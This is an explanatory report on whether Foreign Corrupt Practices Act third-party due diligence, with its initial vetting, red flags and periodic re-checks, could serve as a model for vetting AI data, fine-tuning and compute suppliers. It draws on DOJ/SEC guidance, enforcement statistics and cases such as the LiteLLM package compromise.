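# Foreign Corrupt Practices Act due diligence as a model for vetting and re-vetting AI suppliers

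## What is being compared, and why?

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) is the 1977 United States law against bribing foreign officials to win business. Bribes are often paid through sales agents, distributors and other go-betweens. Companies that fear prosecution have therefore learned to investigate the outside people and firms that act for them or supply them, first before hiring and then throughout the relationship. AI companies also rely on outsiders when they buy training data, pay other firms to train a model further for a particular use, and rent the servers on which models run. It is an open question whether an initial check followed by re-checks would serve AI companies as well, because an AI supplier and what it delivers can both change soon after the first check.

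One example is LiteLLM, an open-source library that programmers use to connect their applications to AI services. The company behind it also sells an enterprise version, and a buyer vetting that company would have found its credentials in order. TechInformed reported that its enterprise page advertised two common ones: SOC 2 Type 2, an auditor's report on whether a firm's security controls worked over a period of time, and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Then, on March 24, 2026, two malicious versions of the library appeared on PyPI, the public site from which Python programmers download packages. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

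That was long enough to reach Mercor, a start-up that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the attackers had written the code to harvest login credentials, and that Mercor described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected. An extortion gang claimed to hold as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. Reports that the data included AI companies' own datasets remained unconfirmed. Meta still suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigating, as The Next Web reported in *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

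LiteLLM believes that the compromise came in through Trivy, a tool in its security-scanning process. Customers who ran its official Docker image, a ready-made package that fixes the version of every component, were not affected. The same supplier, with the same certificates, was therefore offering a safe product and a dangerous one that morning, and the only difference was in the artifact (the particular thing delivered). The certificates may not have had much value. Delve, the firm that reportedly handled them, was at the time denying an anonymous accusation that it issued "fake" reports, and LiteLLM has since said that it will seek recertification. But even a flawless audit would hardly have helped, since an auditor can only vouch for the period under review.

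### The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act

Congress passed the FCPA after the Watergate scandal, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, discovered that more than 400 American companies had paid hundreds of millions of dollars in bribes to foreign officials. Companies had kept slush funds and falsified their accounts to hide the payments, which is why the Act has one set of rules about bribes and another about bookkeeping. *A Resource Guide to the U.S. Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, by the US Department of Justice and the SEC, recounts this history.

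The FCPA's anti-bribery provisions forbid corrupt payments, in cash or anything else of value, to foreign officials to obtain or keep business. They bind US persons and businesses, certain foreigners who act while on US territory, and "issuers", which are companies, wherever headquartered, that list securities in the United States or must file reports with the SEC.

The accounting provisions apply to issuers, not private companies. An issuer must keep books that reflect its transactions accurately and "in reasonable detail". It must also maintain internal controls that give "reasonable assurances" that, among other things, transactions happen only with management's authorization. Both phrases mean the level of detail and assurance that would satisfy prudent officials in running their own affairs. The bookkeeping rule has no minimum amount, so recording even a small bribe as a consulting fee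 violates it. A company can be liable for the false entry even if an element of the bribery offense is missing.

The Department of Justice (DOJ) brings criminal cases and civil bribery cases against persons and businesses that are not issuers. The SEC brings civil cases against issuers and the people who act for them. The DOJ paused enforcement for four months in 2025, according to Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update* (2026), and has since resumed it. The SEC had brought no new FCPA action in 2026 by mid-July, according to Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026).

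### "Any person, while knowing"

A single clause of the Act covers third parties. Besides payments to officials themselves, the U.S. Code, under *Prohibited foreign trade practices by issuers*, forbids an issuer to give anything of value to "any person, while knowing that all or a portion" of it will go to a foreign official for a corrupt purpose. The rule applied to a French bank and a US investment firm that paid a sales agent more than $90 million in commissions. The agent used part of the money to bribe officials so that Libyan state institutions would place about $3.66 billion with the two firms, which together paid some $600 million in penalties.

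Liability then depends on what "knowing" means. Ordinarily, a person knows of a circumstance if they are aware of it or firmly believe it exists. Congress added a wider sense, under which a person also knows of a circumstance if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe it does not. Congress meant this to cover executives who deliberately avoid learning of likely wrongdoing, which it called the "head-in-the-sand" problem and lawyers call willful blindness.

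*United States v. Kozeny* shows how a court distinguished conscious avoidance from negligence. The defendant, a businessman, had joined a scheme to pay officials in Azerbaijan to privatize the state oil company. At the 2009 trial, the judge told jurors that conscious avoidance could count as knowledge, and they convicted him. He argued on appeal that this instruction had let them convict for mere negligence. The appeals court disagreed in 2011, citing evidence that he knew corruption was pervasive in Azerbaijan and knew his business partner's reputation. He had also set up two US companies as a shield against liability, and had voiced concern on a conference call about whether the partner was bribing officials. In the court's view, someone with such "serious concerns" who "worked to avoid learning exactly what [he] was doing" was not just careless.

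A company that hires a corrupt agent without suspecting it lacks the knowledge this clause requires, even if it hired carelessly. Proof of knowledge is usually circumstantial. According to the law firm Willkie, it typically consists of showing that the person was aware of red flags and failed to resolve them. Red flags are facts that suggest a heightened risk of misconduct and call for more inquiry. The DOJ and the SEC list several: a commission too large for the work, a contract that describes the services only vaguely, a consultant from an unrelated line of business, a shell company in an offshore jurisdiction, and an agent who joined the deal because the official insisted.

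No provision of the Act expressly requires a company to vet anyone. The bribery section comes closest by letting the Attorney General issue "general precautionary procedures which issuers may use on a voluntary basis", and the accounting provisions let each issuer design controls that suit its circumstances. The DOJ and the SEC recommend due diligence as a way to reduce risk, in a guide they label non-binding. Vetting is better understood as a response to the Act's knowledge standard. A company that has investigated an agent and resolved any concerns it found has good grounds to argue that it believed no bribe would follow. But if its vetting records are full of warnings that nobody acted on, prosecutors can use them as evidence against it.

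The wording also gives a reason to check again, although this is an inference from the text. The prohibition applies to each payment, and "while knowing" refers to what the company knows when it makes that payment. Suppose an agent passes every check in January, and in June the company learns that the agent's business partner has become a minister. The July commission is a new payment, so the clause applies to what the company knows in July.

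### The AI supply chain as a graph

A bribery case often involves a short chain of a company, an agent and an official, while AI products come from something closer to a web. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) model this web as a directed graph, a set of points connected by arrows. Each point, or node, represents a component, such as a dataset or a model, and the organization that owns it. An arrow from one node to another means that someone used the first component to make the second. A model's parents are the components that feed directly into it, and its ancestors include the parents' own sources, however far back they go.

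Their example is an app that transcribes and summarizes doctors' visits. One organization trains a general language model, the app developer fine-tunes it (trains it further on narrower material), and two hospitals provide the patient data.

A slight extension brings in all three kinds of purchase. Suppose that the app developer, as the buyer, gets the hospital records from a data vendor that cleans and labels them, hires an outside fine-tuner to do the training, and rents servers from a compute supplier for both the training and the finished app. The buyer now has three contracts. It may have none with the hospitals, with the people who label records for the vendor, or with the developer of the language model that the fine-tuner started from. (The compute node is an addition here. Hopkins and colleagues confine their analysis to models and datasets and leave compute to future work. A software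 tool like LiteLLM would not appear on their graph either, and that is where Mercor's trouble began.)

The graph helps show what a buyer cannot see. A firm generally knows its parents and perhaps their parents, but little beyond that. Hopkins and colleagues call whatever happens among more distant ancestors "hidden interactions". In the app example, the language model may already have trained on some of the records the vendor is selling. The app could then be overconfident about those patients, and its developer would not know to watch for it.

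The buyer also cannot undo everything that happens upstream, because each firm controls only its own step. In the paper's definition, control is "dispersed" when a firm further up can change its component so that the buyer cannot restore the old behavior by adjusting its own step. An update to the language model might do this, and the buyer would have to find another supplier or live with the result. Hopkins and colleagues compare the product to a blended soup, whose ingredients cannot be separated afterwards. Different combinations of upstream steps can produce a model that behaves the same way, so nobody can determine its origins from its behavior.

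These definitions are not evidence of how often such things happen. The paper's experiments cover two narrower matters, and the results are consistent with its account. Explanations of a model's decisions became less faithful as the chain grew longer and wider, and fairness choices in an upstream model changed the trade-offs available to the models built on it.

Composer 2, a coding model that the software company Cursor released in March 2026, is a real example of such a chain. Cursor's announcement did not mention that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. This came to light only after Kimi employees examined the model, as The Decoder reported in *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026), and a Cursor co-founder conceded that "it was a miss" not to mention it. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026)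 does name the base model and describes how Cursor trained it further on a large, mostly code dataset, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks. According to Moonshot's statement, reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), Cursor trained and ran the model on the hosted platform of a third firm, Fireworks, under an authorized partnership. Nobody has shown that any customer was harmed, but a customer who had vetted Cursor and relied on the announcement would not have known that Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's model.

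### What ordinary vendor checks miss

Professionals who vet vendors complain that their usual methods were not made for AI suppliers. ISACA (2025), an association of IT auditors and risk managers, reported on a session that two of its members gave at the RSA security conference. Dooshima Dabo'Adzuana argued that traditional risk models no longer suffice, because AI adds "biases, hallucinations, model drift, and changes in the supply chain". (Model drift is a gradual change in how a model performs once it is in use.) Mary Carmichael described organizations that think they can stop monitoring once they have a chatbot ready to use. In *The hidden fragility of AI supply chains*, the analyst Gözüküçük-Ugurlu writes that procurement teams rely on updated contract language and existing relationships with big suppliers, often with little idea of what the outside system involves.

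This evidence is testimony from experience. Neither piece includes a count of the changes that vendor checks have missed, and ISACA offers courses and credentials in auditing AI, so it has something to gain from the alarm. The speakers' remedy, a six-step checklist, still follows the two-stage design, with due diligence before the contract and regular reassessment after it. They object to what the checks cover and to firms that skip the second stage.

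An ordinary periodic vendor review should catch some changes, such as a new part-owner. In June 2025 Meta took a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, a company that labeled data for Google and OpenAI among others, and hired its chief executive (Axios, *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake*, 2025). Meta's rivals now had to consider what it might learn about their projects. Google, Scale's largest customer, reportedly planned to leave (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI left too, but a spokesperson said it had begun winding down the work before the deal because it needed more specialized data (Metz, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*, 2025). Metz also reported that OpenAI was turning to newer vendors, including Mercor. The Meta deal was in the headlines, but an annual questionnaire would not catch two bad files that disappear within the hour.

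### Four tests for the comparison

No published work appears to compare FCPA vetting with the vetting of AI suppliers in full. A method transfers if the conditions that made it work in its old setting are present in the new one. For anti-bribery vetting, these seem to be the kind of risk, the evidence, the leverage and the remedy. This list is an inference from the law and the cases above. Both kinds of vetting can include a first check and later ones, but that similarity proves little, since elevators are also inspected repeatedly. A data vendor may meet a condition that a compute supplier fails.

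**Risk.** Anti-bribery vetting looks for people who hide an intent to do wrong. The harm from a bribe depends on where the company's money goes, while the harm from an AI purchase depends on what the product contains or does. Some AI suppliers may cheat, for instance by selling data they had no right to sell. But LiteLLM was a victim, and a developer who updates a language model may have done nothing wrong. If most harmful changes involve no wrongdoing at the supplier, asking about its character and owners won't reveal them.

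**Evidence.** A company can see many FCPA red flags in its own paperwork, such as the size of a commission or the bank account on an invoice. A poisoned dataset may leave no such trace. But a buyer can run tests on a model before using it, which isn't possible with a sales agent. A buyer can also compare a file's checksum, a short fingerprint that changes when the file does, with a published one; LiteLLM posted checksums for its audited releases after the attack. The evidence could therefore be better than in bribery cases for some changes and much worse for others. A re-check is useful only if it can detect the changes that do damage, at a price buyers will pay.

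**Leverage.** A company can withhold an agent's commission until the agent answers its questions, and it can write a contract that includes audit rights, which let it inspect records, systems or premises. Google and Meta could threaten a data vendor with the loss of a very large customer. A small app developer that rents servers from a large cloud company can threaten very little, and it has no contract with the cloud company's own suppliers. Fear of the "knowing" clause gives companies a reason to pay for FCPA checks, so the test includes whether AI buyers face equally strong pressure.

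**Remedy.** When a company stops paying a corrupt agent, it stops funding that agent's bribes, though it may still be liable for past ones. Ending a contract with a data vendor does much less, because the vendor's data has already shaped every model trained on it. The buyer may have to go back to an earlier version of the model, if it kept one, and retrain. A buyer that leaves a compute supplier can move its work to other servers, but it cannot take back anything the old supplier's staff or an intruder has already copied.

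## How does FCPA due diligence work before and after a third party is hired?

US authorities have set out what they expect of FCPA due diligence in two documents. In the *Resource Guide*, the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explain how they interpret and enforce the Act. They first published it in 2012 and released a second edition in July 2020, as the law firm AGG noted in *DOJ and SEC Publish Second Edition*. The DOJ's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) is a set of questions for prosecutors judging how seriously a company under investigation had tried to prevent misconduct.

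Both documents give third parties a section of their own, for good reason. The law firm White & Case (2023) reports that about 90% of FCPA enforcement matters between 1978 and 2023 involved an intermediary such as a sales agent, consultant or distributor. (Those are the schemes that authorities caught, so the figure cannot show how many intermediaries are corrupt.)

How much due diligence is enough depends on the industry, the country, the deal and the company's history with the third party. But the DOJ and the SEC say three principles always apply. A company should understand the third party's qualifications and associations, understand the business reason for including it in the deal, and keep monitoring the relationship in some form after the hire.

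### Sorting third parties by risk

A company with a thousand third parties cannot investigate all of them closely. The DOJ and the SEC consider identical due diligence on every agent "often counterproductive" because it takes time away from the agents who pose the greatest risk. In their example, a $50 million contract with a government agency in a high-risk country deserves more scrutiny than routine gifts and entertainment. A company should also investigate more closely when the business brings it into frequent contact with governments, regulators, or customs and immigration officers, and it should consider how and how much it will pay the third party.

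The sorting also affects how the authorities treat a later violation. A company that focused in good faith on its riskiest dealings can get "meaningful credit" for its compliance program even if it failed to prevent a violation in a low-risk area. A company that skimped on diligence for a large, risky deal can expect less credit.

Neither agency prescribes a set of risk tiers, so companies draw up their own. According to Compliance Week's *CW survey finds compliance teams struggling to scale due diligence*, GAN Integrity, which sells compliance software, ran the survey for *The State of Third-Party Due Diligence 2025* (2025) with a trade publication in March and April 2025, and 181 professionals responded, most of them in compliance and risk. More than half of the organizations managed over 500 third parties, and 22% managed over 1,000. On average, about 21% of third parties were rated high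 or very high risk, GAN Integrity reports, while 35% went through enhanced due diligence, which is a deeper investigation than the standard one. If the two averages are comparable, companies also apply enhanced due diligence to some third parties that they do not rate as high-risk.

Joe Zier, a leader of the FCPA practice at the accounting firm Deloitte, said in FM magazine's *Despite exposure to corruption risk, due diligence on third-party business partners remains low* in 2012 that companies with many third parties usually run due diligence only on the few that they "perceive intuitively to be at risk". Generally, he said, the ones they skip get them into trouble. This is one practitioner's impression, and his firm sold such reviews, but it is plausible. A company has to sort its third parties before it investigates them, so it decides how closely to look at each one when it knows least.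 Once a third party has a low risk rating, nobody has much reason to look at it again.

Respondents to the 2025 survey consistently checked the third parties they dealt with directly, but Compliance Week found that oversight "drops sharply beyond the first tier". Many respondents blamed limited data, a lack of tools and too few staff. AI buyers would start with the same weakness, since the "hidden interactions" that Hopkins and colleagues describe occur among suppliers that have no contract with the buyer.

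### Checks before the hire

The DOJ and the SEC use a hypothetical example to show how a careful company handles a risky third party. Company A, a US issuer, wants to start doing business in a country with a high risk of corruption, where the Ministry of Immigration may award a contract worth $50 million. Company A's senior vice president of international sales suggests hiring a local businessman, who assures the company that he has strong ties to political and government leaders. The company agrees to pay him a large monthly retainer and, if it wins the contract, a success fee of 3%, or $1.5 million. In return, he must use his "best efforts" to help the company win.

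The agencies list six reasons to look more closely: the country, the size and importance of the deal, the fact that Company A has never used this consultant before, his political ties, the success fee, and the vague description of his services. None of these is evidence of a bribe, and the agencies write that there is "nothing inherently illegal" about hiring a well-connected person to do legitimate work.

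Company A would first run background and reference checks on the consultant, look into his business reputation, and closely examine his relationships with officials, especially those at the Ministry of Immigration. The agencies expect scrutiny to increase as red flags surface, so the company cannot fix the amount of work in advance. For instance, if a reference mentions that the consultant's cousin works at the ministry, the company would have to find out what the cousin does there.

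Company A also needs a reason to hire him, such as his knowledge of the local tender rules or his experience installing similar systems elsewhere. If he offers only his acquaintance with the people who will award the contract, the company should be able to name a lawful task that this acquaintance will help him do. The agencies also suggest looking at when the third party joined the business. A consultant brought in a week before the ministry decides has little time to do useful work.

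The contract comes next. It should state exactly which services the consultant will provide and what he will hand over, such as written status reports, rather than just promise "best efforts". Otherwise, Company A can't later check his invoices against the work he agreed to do. Company A may also want to have the consultant promise to obey the FCPA and other anti-corruption laws, train him in what they require, and reserve audit rights.

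The consultant's pay should be in line with what others in the same industry and country earn for similar work, because an inflated fee can fund a bribe. Suppose that comparable consultants charge $300,000 for a similar project. The success fee alone would exceed that by $1.2 million, and Company A should want to know what the extra money is for. A success fee is also a concern because the consultant earns it only if an official makes a decision in the company's favor.

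Finally, someone other than the executive who wants the sale has to approve the hire. White & Case found that most companies involve their compliance and ethics teams in reviewing and approving potential third parties. But requiring approval does not ensure that the vetting was adequate. The DOJ and the SEC describe an SEC case in which a parent company's legal department approved an agent despite a lack of documented due diligence.

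### The red flags

The DOJ and the SEC list eight common red flags without explaining each one, but the reasons are not hard to infer from how bribes reach officials. Some red flags can appear during the initial check, and others may appear only after the relationship begins.

| Red flag | What it may reveal | When the company can notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive commission for an agent or consultant | The amount above a fair fee may be the bribe money | When the two sides agree on pay, and with each invoice |
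| Unreasonably large discount for a distributor | The distributor can resell at the usual price and pass the difference to an official | At each price negotiation |
| "Consulting agreement" with only vaguely described services | There may be no real work, and nobody could prove otherwise | When lawyers draft the contract |
| Consultant from a different line of business | The consultant may be selling access to officials instead of expertise | During the background check |
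| Third party related to, or closely associated with, the official | Money that reaches the third party can easily reach the official | During the background check, or later if an associate takes office |
| Third party joined the deal because the official asked or insisted | The official may have chosen who will carry the bribe | During negotiations with the customer |
| Third party is merely an offshore shell company | Someone may be hiding the real owner | During the background check, or when a new company appears in the deal |
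| Request for payment to an offshore account | The third party may want to keep the money out of local view | Often only when the first invoice arrives |

Each red flag may have an innocent explanation. A distributor may need a bigger discount because a job is unusually expensive, and an offshore company may exist for lawful tax reasons. The hiring company needs to find out which explanation is true and record how it did so.

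### Monitoring after the hire

The DOJ and the SEC mention four forms of ongoing monitoring that may be appropriate: updating due diligence periodically, exercising audit rights, training the third party periodically, and asking it to certify its compliance each year.

Updated due diligence repeats the initial check to see which answers have changed. It can show that a consultant has a new business partner, or that an old partner now works for a ministry. An audit goes further by examining the third party's own records, where Company A might find a payment to a ministry official's brother. But Company A can do an audit only if the contract allows it and the company is willing to annoy a useful third party.

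Anti-corruption training may keep an honest distributor from making a mistake and makes it harder for a dishonest one to plead ignorance, but it does not detect misconduct. According to White & Case, only a minority of companies require it for third parties. An annual certification costs even less, but a corrupt agent can simply sign it. A false certification may still give the company grounds to end the contract, if the contract provides for that.

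The agencies also suggest that a company confirm, and document, that the third party is actually doing the work it is paid for. Readers could easily miss this check because the agencies discuss it under the business reason for the hire, not under monitoring. In Company A's case, they add that the consultant's payment requests should have proper supporting documents before anyone approves them. A consultant who bills monthly would therefore face a small re-check every month, even if the company updates his background check much less often. This may be how anti-bribery vetting copes with long gaps between formal reviews, since the payment is the dangerous moment and the company controls it.

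The DOJ, which companies can ask for an opinion on a planned transaction, has approved in advance at least one plan that combined due diligence before a grant with controls after it. A foreign government agency had told the Eurasian subsidiary of a US non-governmental organization that it could not become a bank unless it made a grant to a local microfinance institution. The subsidiary proposed to give $1.42 million. A request from officials that money go to a local recipient looks a lot like a red flag, but the DOJ and the SEC report that the subsidiary chose the recipient through a three-stage due diligence process. It also planned to monitor and audit the grant, earmark the funds for building up the institution's capacity, forbid payments to its board members, and add anti-corruption terms. The DOJ replied that it would take no enforcement action. The subsidiary could go ahead despite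 the suspicious request, but it needed controls on how the money was used after the grant.

### When a known distributor needs a new check

In the second version of the Company A story, the DOJ and the SEC replace the unknown consultant with a distributor that the company has often used. A distributor earns its money by buying a company's products at a discount and reselling them. The distributor in this story brought the ministry project to Company A and now says that the standard discount will not cover its costs for warehousing, distribution, installation, marketing and training. It wants a much larger discount or a contribution to its marketing. Company A has sometimes granted discounts of this size in unusual circumstances.

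The distributor also reports that procurement officials at the ministry would strongly prefer Company A to hire a particular local firm as a subcontractor. The firm would do the installation and training, along with other services that the distributor would normally provide. One of the firm's principals is an official in a different ministry.

These two requests are inconsistent, because the distributor wants more money to cover installation and training while somebody else takes over that work. Suppose the ministry pays $50 million and the distributor's discount rises from 10% to 20% of that price. The distributor keeps an extra $5 million, and Company A never receives an invoice for it, so Company A's accounts would show only a less profitable sale.

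So the distributor needs a new check, even if everything in its old file is still true. When a company already has a relationship with a third party, the agencies write, "transaction-specific due diligence" can be critical even if due diligence on the third party itself raises no initial red flags. The company has to compare the payment with the work it is for. This is the closest the *Resource Guide* comes to inspecting a delivery instead of a supplier. An AI company that receives a new version of a dataset from a vendor it has already vetted is in a similar position, though this is an inference. It would have to look for the change in the data, where it may be much harder to see than a price.

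The local partner needs its own full check because it is new to Company A. Hiring a firm that the customer recommends is not inherently illegal, and neither is hiring a government official for work unrelated to their post. Company A should still ask the principal to confirm that he will have no role in awarding the contract, to tell both ministries about his involvement, and to certify that local law permits it.

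In the story, Company A investigates. The finance officer doubts the discount and cannot see why the company should pay twice for the same services. At a meeting, the distributor and the local partner's principal give vague and inconsistent answers, and the principal seems to know little about the industry. The compliance officer hires investigators, who report that the distributor is reputable, capable and financially stable but has opened an offshore bank account for this deal. The local partner, founded two years earlier, has no experience in the industry and has set up an offshore shell company. Its principal was once the college roommate of a senior official at the Ministry of Immigration.

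The sales executive dismisses these concerns. He tells the compliance officer that what the local partner does with its money "isn't our problem", and that if Company A keeps "harassing" its partners, they will take the deal to a competitor. Both officers sign off with their questions unanswered, partly because they reason that the questionnaires and contractual promises make the distributor and the local partner responsible for acting ethically. Six months later, Company A wins. The finance officer approves payments to the local partner's offshore account, even though the invoices have no supporting detail. The distributor and the local partner use part of their money to bribe ministry officials, and thousands of dollars end up with the sales executive.

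The DOJ and the SEC say the two officers had "the correct instincts" but that Company A may still be liable for the bribes, false books and weak internal controls. The sales executive either knew about the bribes or was willfully blind to them. The agencies say questionnaires and contractual promises are "insufficient", particularly when the risks are obvious.

The agencies wrote the story as a lesson, so it isn't evidence of how often vetting fails in this way. It shows how a company can get a favorable report on a third party and still pay for a corrupt deal, because the distributor with the good reputation was part of the scheme. Company A had a second chance to stop when the bare invoices came in. By then it knew enough to stop, and more investigation would have added little unless somebody had the authority to refuse the sales executive.

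### The questions prosecutors ask

Prosecutors use the DOJ's *Evaluation* to assess the same process after something has gone wrong. Good, Dunn and colleagues (2024), lawyers at Skadden, write in *Key Updates to the DOJ's Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* that the department first published it in 2017 and last updated it on September 23, 2024. They recommend it to companies as a way to see how prosecutors might judge them. The consultancy Forensic Risk Alliance wrote in 2026 that the 2024 version "continues to guide assessments". The Attorney General supplemented it that December with a memorandum on AI, as Robinson (2026) reported in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*.

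Prosecutors start by asking whether a company's compliance program is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. They assess the program both as it was at the time of the offense and as it is when they decide on charges. Their answers can affect the form of any settlement, the size of the penalty and what the company must do afterwards. The Department of Justice says its sample questions are "neither a checklist nor a formula", and some will not matter in a given case.

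Prosecutors first ask whether a company's process for managing third parties matches the risks the company has identified, is part of ordinary purchasing and vendor management, and lets staff review vendors in good time. They also ask how the company uses available data to evaluate a vendor's risk during the relationship. Orrick's *DOJ Updates Corporate Compliance Guidance, Takes Aim at AI, Emerging Technologies* (2024) lists the need for continuous monitoring of third parties among the points the 2024 update highlighted.

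Prosecutors also ask what the business reason for the hire was, whether the contract describes the work, whether the third party did that work, and whether the pay was appropriate. If a third party took part in the misconduct, prosecutors want to know why the company was using it.

They then turn to how the company manages the relationship. They ask whether its incentives for third parties encourage corner-cutting, whether it trains the employees who deal with them, and whether it has audit rights and has ever used them. Use matters because a company can put an audit clause in every contract without intending to audit anyone. The Department of Justice also asks whether a company manages third-party risk "throughout the lifespan of the relationship, or primarily during the onboarding process". This question covers both stages of due diligence, and a company with extensive records from the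 year of the hire but none after it would struggle to give a good answer.

Prosecutors also ask whether the company tracks red flags, how it dealt with them, and whether it has suspended, terminated or audited a similar third party before. They ask whether it keeps a record of third parties that failed due diligence or lost their contracts, and whether it takes steps to stop anyone from hiring them again. Without such a record, a sales office in one country could hire an agent that another office had just dismissed.

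Prosecutors also ask, about the company's assessment of its own risks, whether its periodic review is only a "snapshot" in time or draws on continuous access to operational data. The Department of Justice does not ask this about each third party, but a company that wanted to satisfy prosecutors on both points would probably do more than repeat the same questionnaire every few years. It might, for example, watch for unusual commissions as they appear in its accounts.

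All of these are questions for an investigation, and most companies will never hear a prosecutor ask them.

### How often companies check again

In the *Resource Guide*, the DOJ and the SEC recommend updating due diligence "periodically" but set no interval. They suggest a schedule for only one form of monitoring, the yearly certification. More generally, they say that how often a company tests its compliance program may vary with its size and complexity. They also suggest a new review after an acquisition, when the buyer should consider re-evaluating third parties under its own standards.

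Good figures on how often companies repeat due diligence are scarce. The closest come from a 2023 survey by White & Case and the accounting firm KPMG of 201 senior decision-makers from more than 30 countries, according to Global Relay. White & Case reports as a main finding that companies conduct due diligence at the start of a relationship and periodically afterwards. But the published intervals are for audits, which cost more than updating a background check.

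Regular audits of third parties are uncommon. In White & Case's *2023 Global compliance risk benchmarking survey* (2023), 11% of respondents said they audited third parties every year for compliance with anti-corruption requirements, and another 11% did so regularly but not annually. The remaining 78% audited irregularly in response to triggering events, did no audits, or did not know. Companies assessed their own corruption risks more regularly. In the same survey, 47% carried out a documented assessment every year, 14% did so at longer regular intervals, 17% did so irregularly, and 11% did none.

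Canadian Underwriter (2016) reported that 27% of the 330 respondents to an older online poll by Dow Jones Risk and Compliance and MetricStream Research said they monitored their business partners at least quarterly. This does not contradict the lower figures for audits, because monitoring can mean anything from an automatic search of news and sanctions lists to a visit from an investigator. The surveys cannot show whether re-checks have become more frequent, since they asked different people about different activities. They also rely on companies' own accounts of their diligence.

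A company can audit only after a triggering event without being careless. Company A's distributor needed a new check as soon as it asked for a bigger discount, regardless of when its next review was scheduled. Company A could easily notice that event because the distributor had to ask it for the discount. But an agent whose business partner joins a ministry has no similar need to tell the company, which may learn of the change only when it next updates its due diligence.

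## How well has two-stage vetting worked?

Nobody can count the bribes that due diligence has prevented, because a bribe that was never paid leaves no court record. The evidence is indirect. Authorities publish figures and case summaries about the bribery they have caught, and researchers have studied what happens when inspectors visit the same factories repeatedly.

### Statistics on the bribery that came to light

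Most known foreign bribery goes through intermediaries rather than the company's own staff. The *Foreign Bribery Report* (2014) from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, covers 427 cases concluded after the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention took effect in 1999. According to Mondaq's *Foreign Bribery Report Issued by OECD*, intermediaries carried out the bribes in 75% of these cases. The intermediaries were agents, distributors and brokers in 41% of cases, and corporate vehicles such as foreign subsidiaries, offshore tax shelters and local consulting firms in another 35%. Vetting outside agents doesn't stop bribes paid through a company's own subsidiary, so ordinary third-party checks could probably have stopped the bribes in fewer than 75% of cases.

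For FCPA cases alone, Gibson Dunn's *Managing Evolving Third Party Risks* (2026) puts the share involving third parties above 90%, in line with White & Case's estimate. That is a good reason to vet third parties, but it can't show whether vetting works. Suppose that without vetting there would be 100 bribery schemes a year, 90 through third parties and 10 through companies' own employees. If vetting stopped half of the third-party schemes, 45 of the remaining 55 would still involve a third party, or 82%. The share would fall by only eight percentage points, even though total bribery fell by 45%. If companies also halved bribery by their own employees, the share would stay at 90%.

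The share of FCPA enforcement actions involving third parties can rise even while vetting improves. Bishop and Leonard (2012), in *Third Parties*, calculated that it rose from 42% in 2005 to 100% in 2011. Worse vetting probably does not explain the increase. Prosecutors may have chosen different cases, or bribers may have switched from direct payments to intermediaries.

The yearly numbers are also small. The *2024 FCPA Year in Review* (2025), from Stanford's FCPA Clearinghouse, lists only ten new bribery schemes for 2024, so a single scheme could move that year's share by ten percentage points. Totals also depend on what is counted, since one scheme can lead to separate actions against a company, its subsidiary and several executives. The Clearinghouse counted 26 enforcement actions in 2024, while Gibson Dunn counted 40.

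By Gibson Dunn's count, actions then fell to six in 2025, the year of the enforcement pause. That 85% drop doesn't mean bribery fell by as much. Which regions appear in enforcement actions also depends on where investigators have been looking. Secretariat's *FCPA Enforcement Where the Bribery Actually Happened* (2026) finds that South America was the most commonly implicated region in the 82 actions it covers, and links this to Lava Jato, a huge Brazilian corruption investigation. The FCPA Clearinghouse cautions in *Statistics & Analytics* that its figures come from public enforcement documents and may not reflect every bribe.

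Enforcement figures also appear years after the conduct they reflect. The average time to conclude a case rose from around two years for cases concluded in 1999 to just over seven by the time of the OECD's report, according to WealthBriefingAsia's *OECD brings out new bribery report*. If a company greatly improved its re-checks this year, any effect might not show up in the statistics for most of a decade.

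Enforcement against one company often doesn't help the next one avoid the same agent. The law firm Foley & Lardner notes that the DOJ and the SEC generally don't name bribe-paying intermediaries in their settlement documents. They have a fair reason, because many of these people and firms are never charged and so never get to defend themselves. But an agent who has paid bribes for one company may then pass another company's background check.

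### A hidden owner in Shanghai

The DOJ and the SEC describe a case in which a company vetted its partners thoroughly and still missed the corruption. The company, a US financial institution, invested in a Shanghai property project with a state-owned entity that acted as the real estate arm of the city's Luwan District. The entity worked through two special purpose vehicles, which are companies set up for a particular deal, and the second bought a 12% stake in the project.

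To vet the state-owned entity, the institution reviewed Chinese government records, talked to people who knew the Shanghai property market, and checked payment records and credit references. It also searched the media, ran background checks on the entity's principals, visited the entity's offices, and called those offices under a pretext. To vet the vehicles, it obtained a letter with bank account details from a Chinese official associated with the entity. An international law firm requested and reviewed 50 documents from the vehicles' Canadian attorney. The institution also interviewed the attorney and the vehicles' managers.

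None of this revealed that the official personally owned nearly 50% of the second vehicle, and through it almost 6% of the project. The vehicle was a channel for corrupt payments. The official, the attorney and the institution's executive in charge of the project had all misrepresented the vehicle as wholly owned by the state entity.

Repeating these checks a year later would probably not have helped, because the lie was already in place the first time and the new answers would have matched the old ones. The list of checks also suggests a weakness, though this is an inference. The institution learned about the state-owned entity partly from records and outsiders, but everything it is known to have learned about the vehicles came from the official, the attorney and the managers. Interviewing the same people again would not have fixed this weakness.

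A useful re-check would have needed a source that these people did not control, such as an ownership register or bank records showing where the vehicle sent its profits. A later check can sometimes draw on evidence that did not exist during the first one, as here, where there were no profits to trace before the deal. But somebody other than the executive in charge would have had to ask for that evidence.

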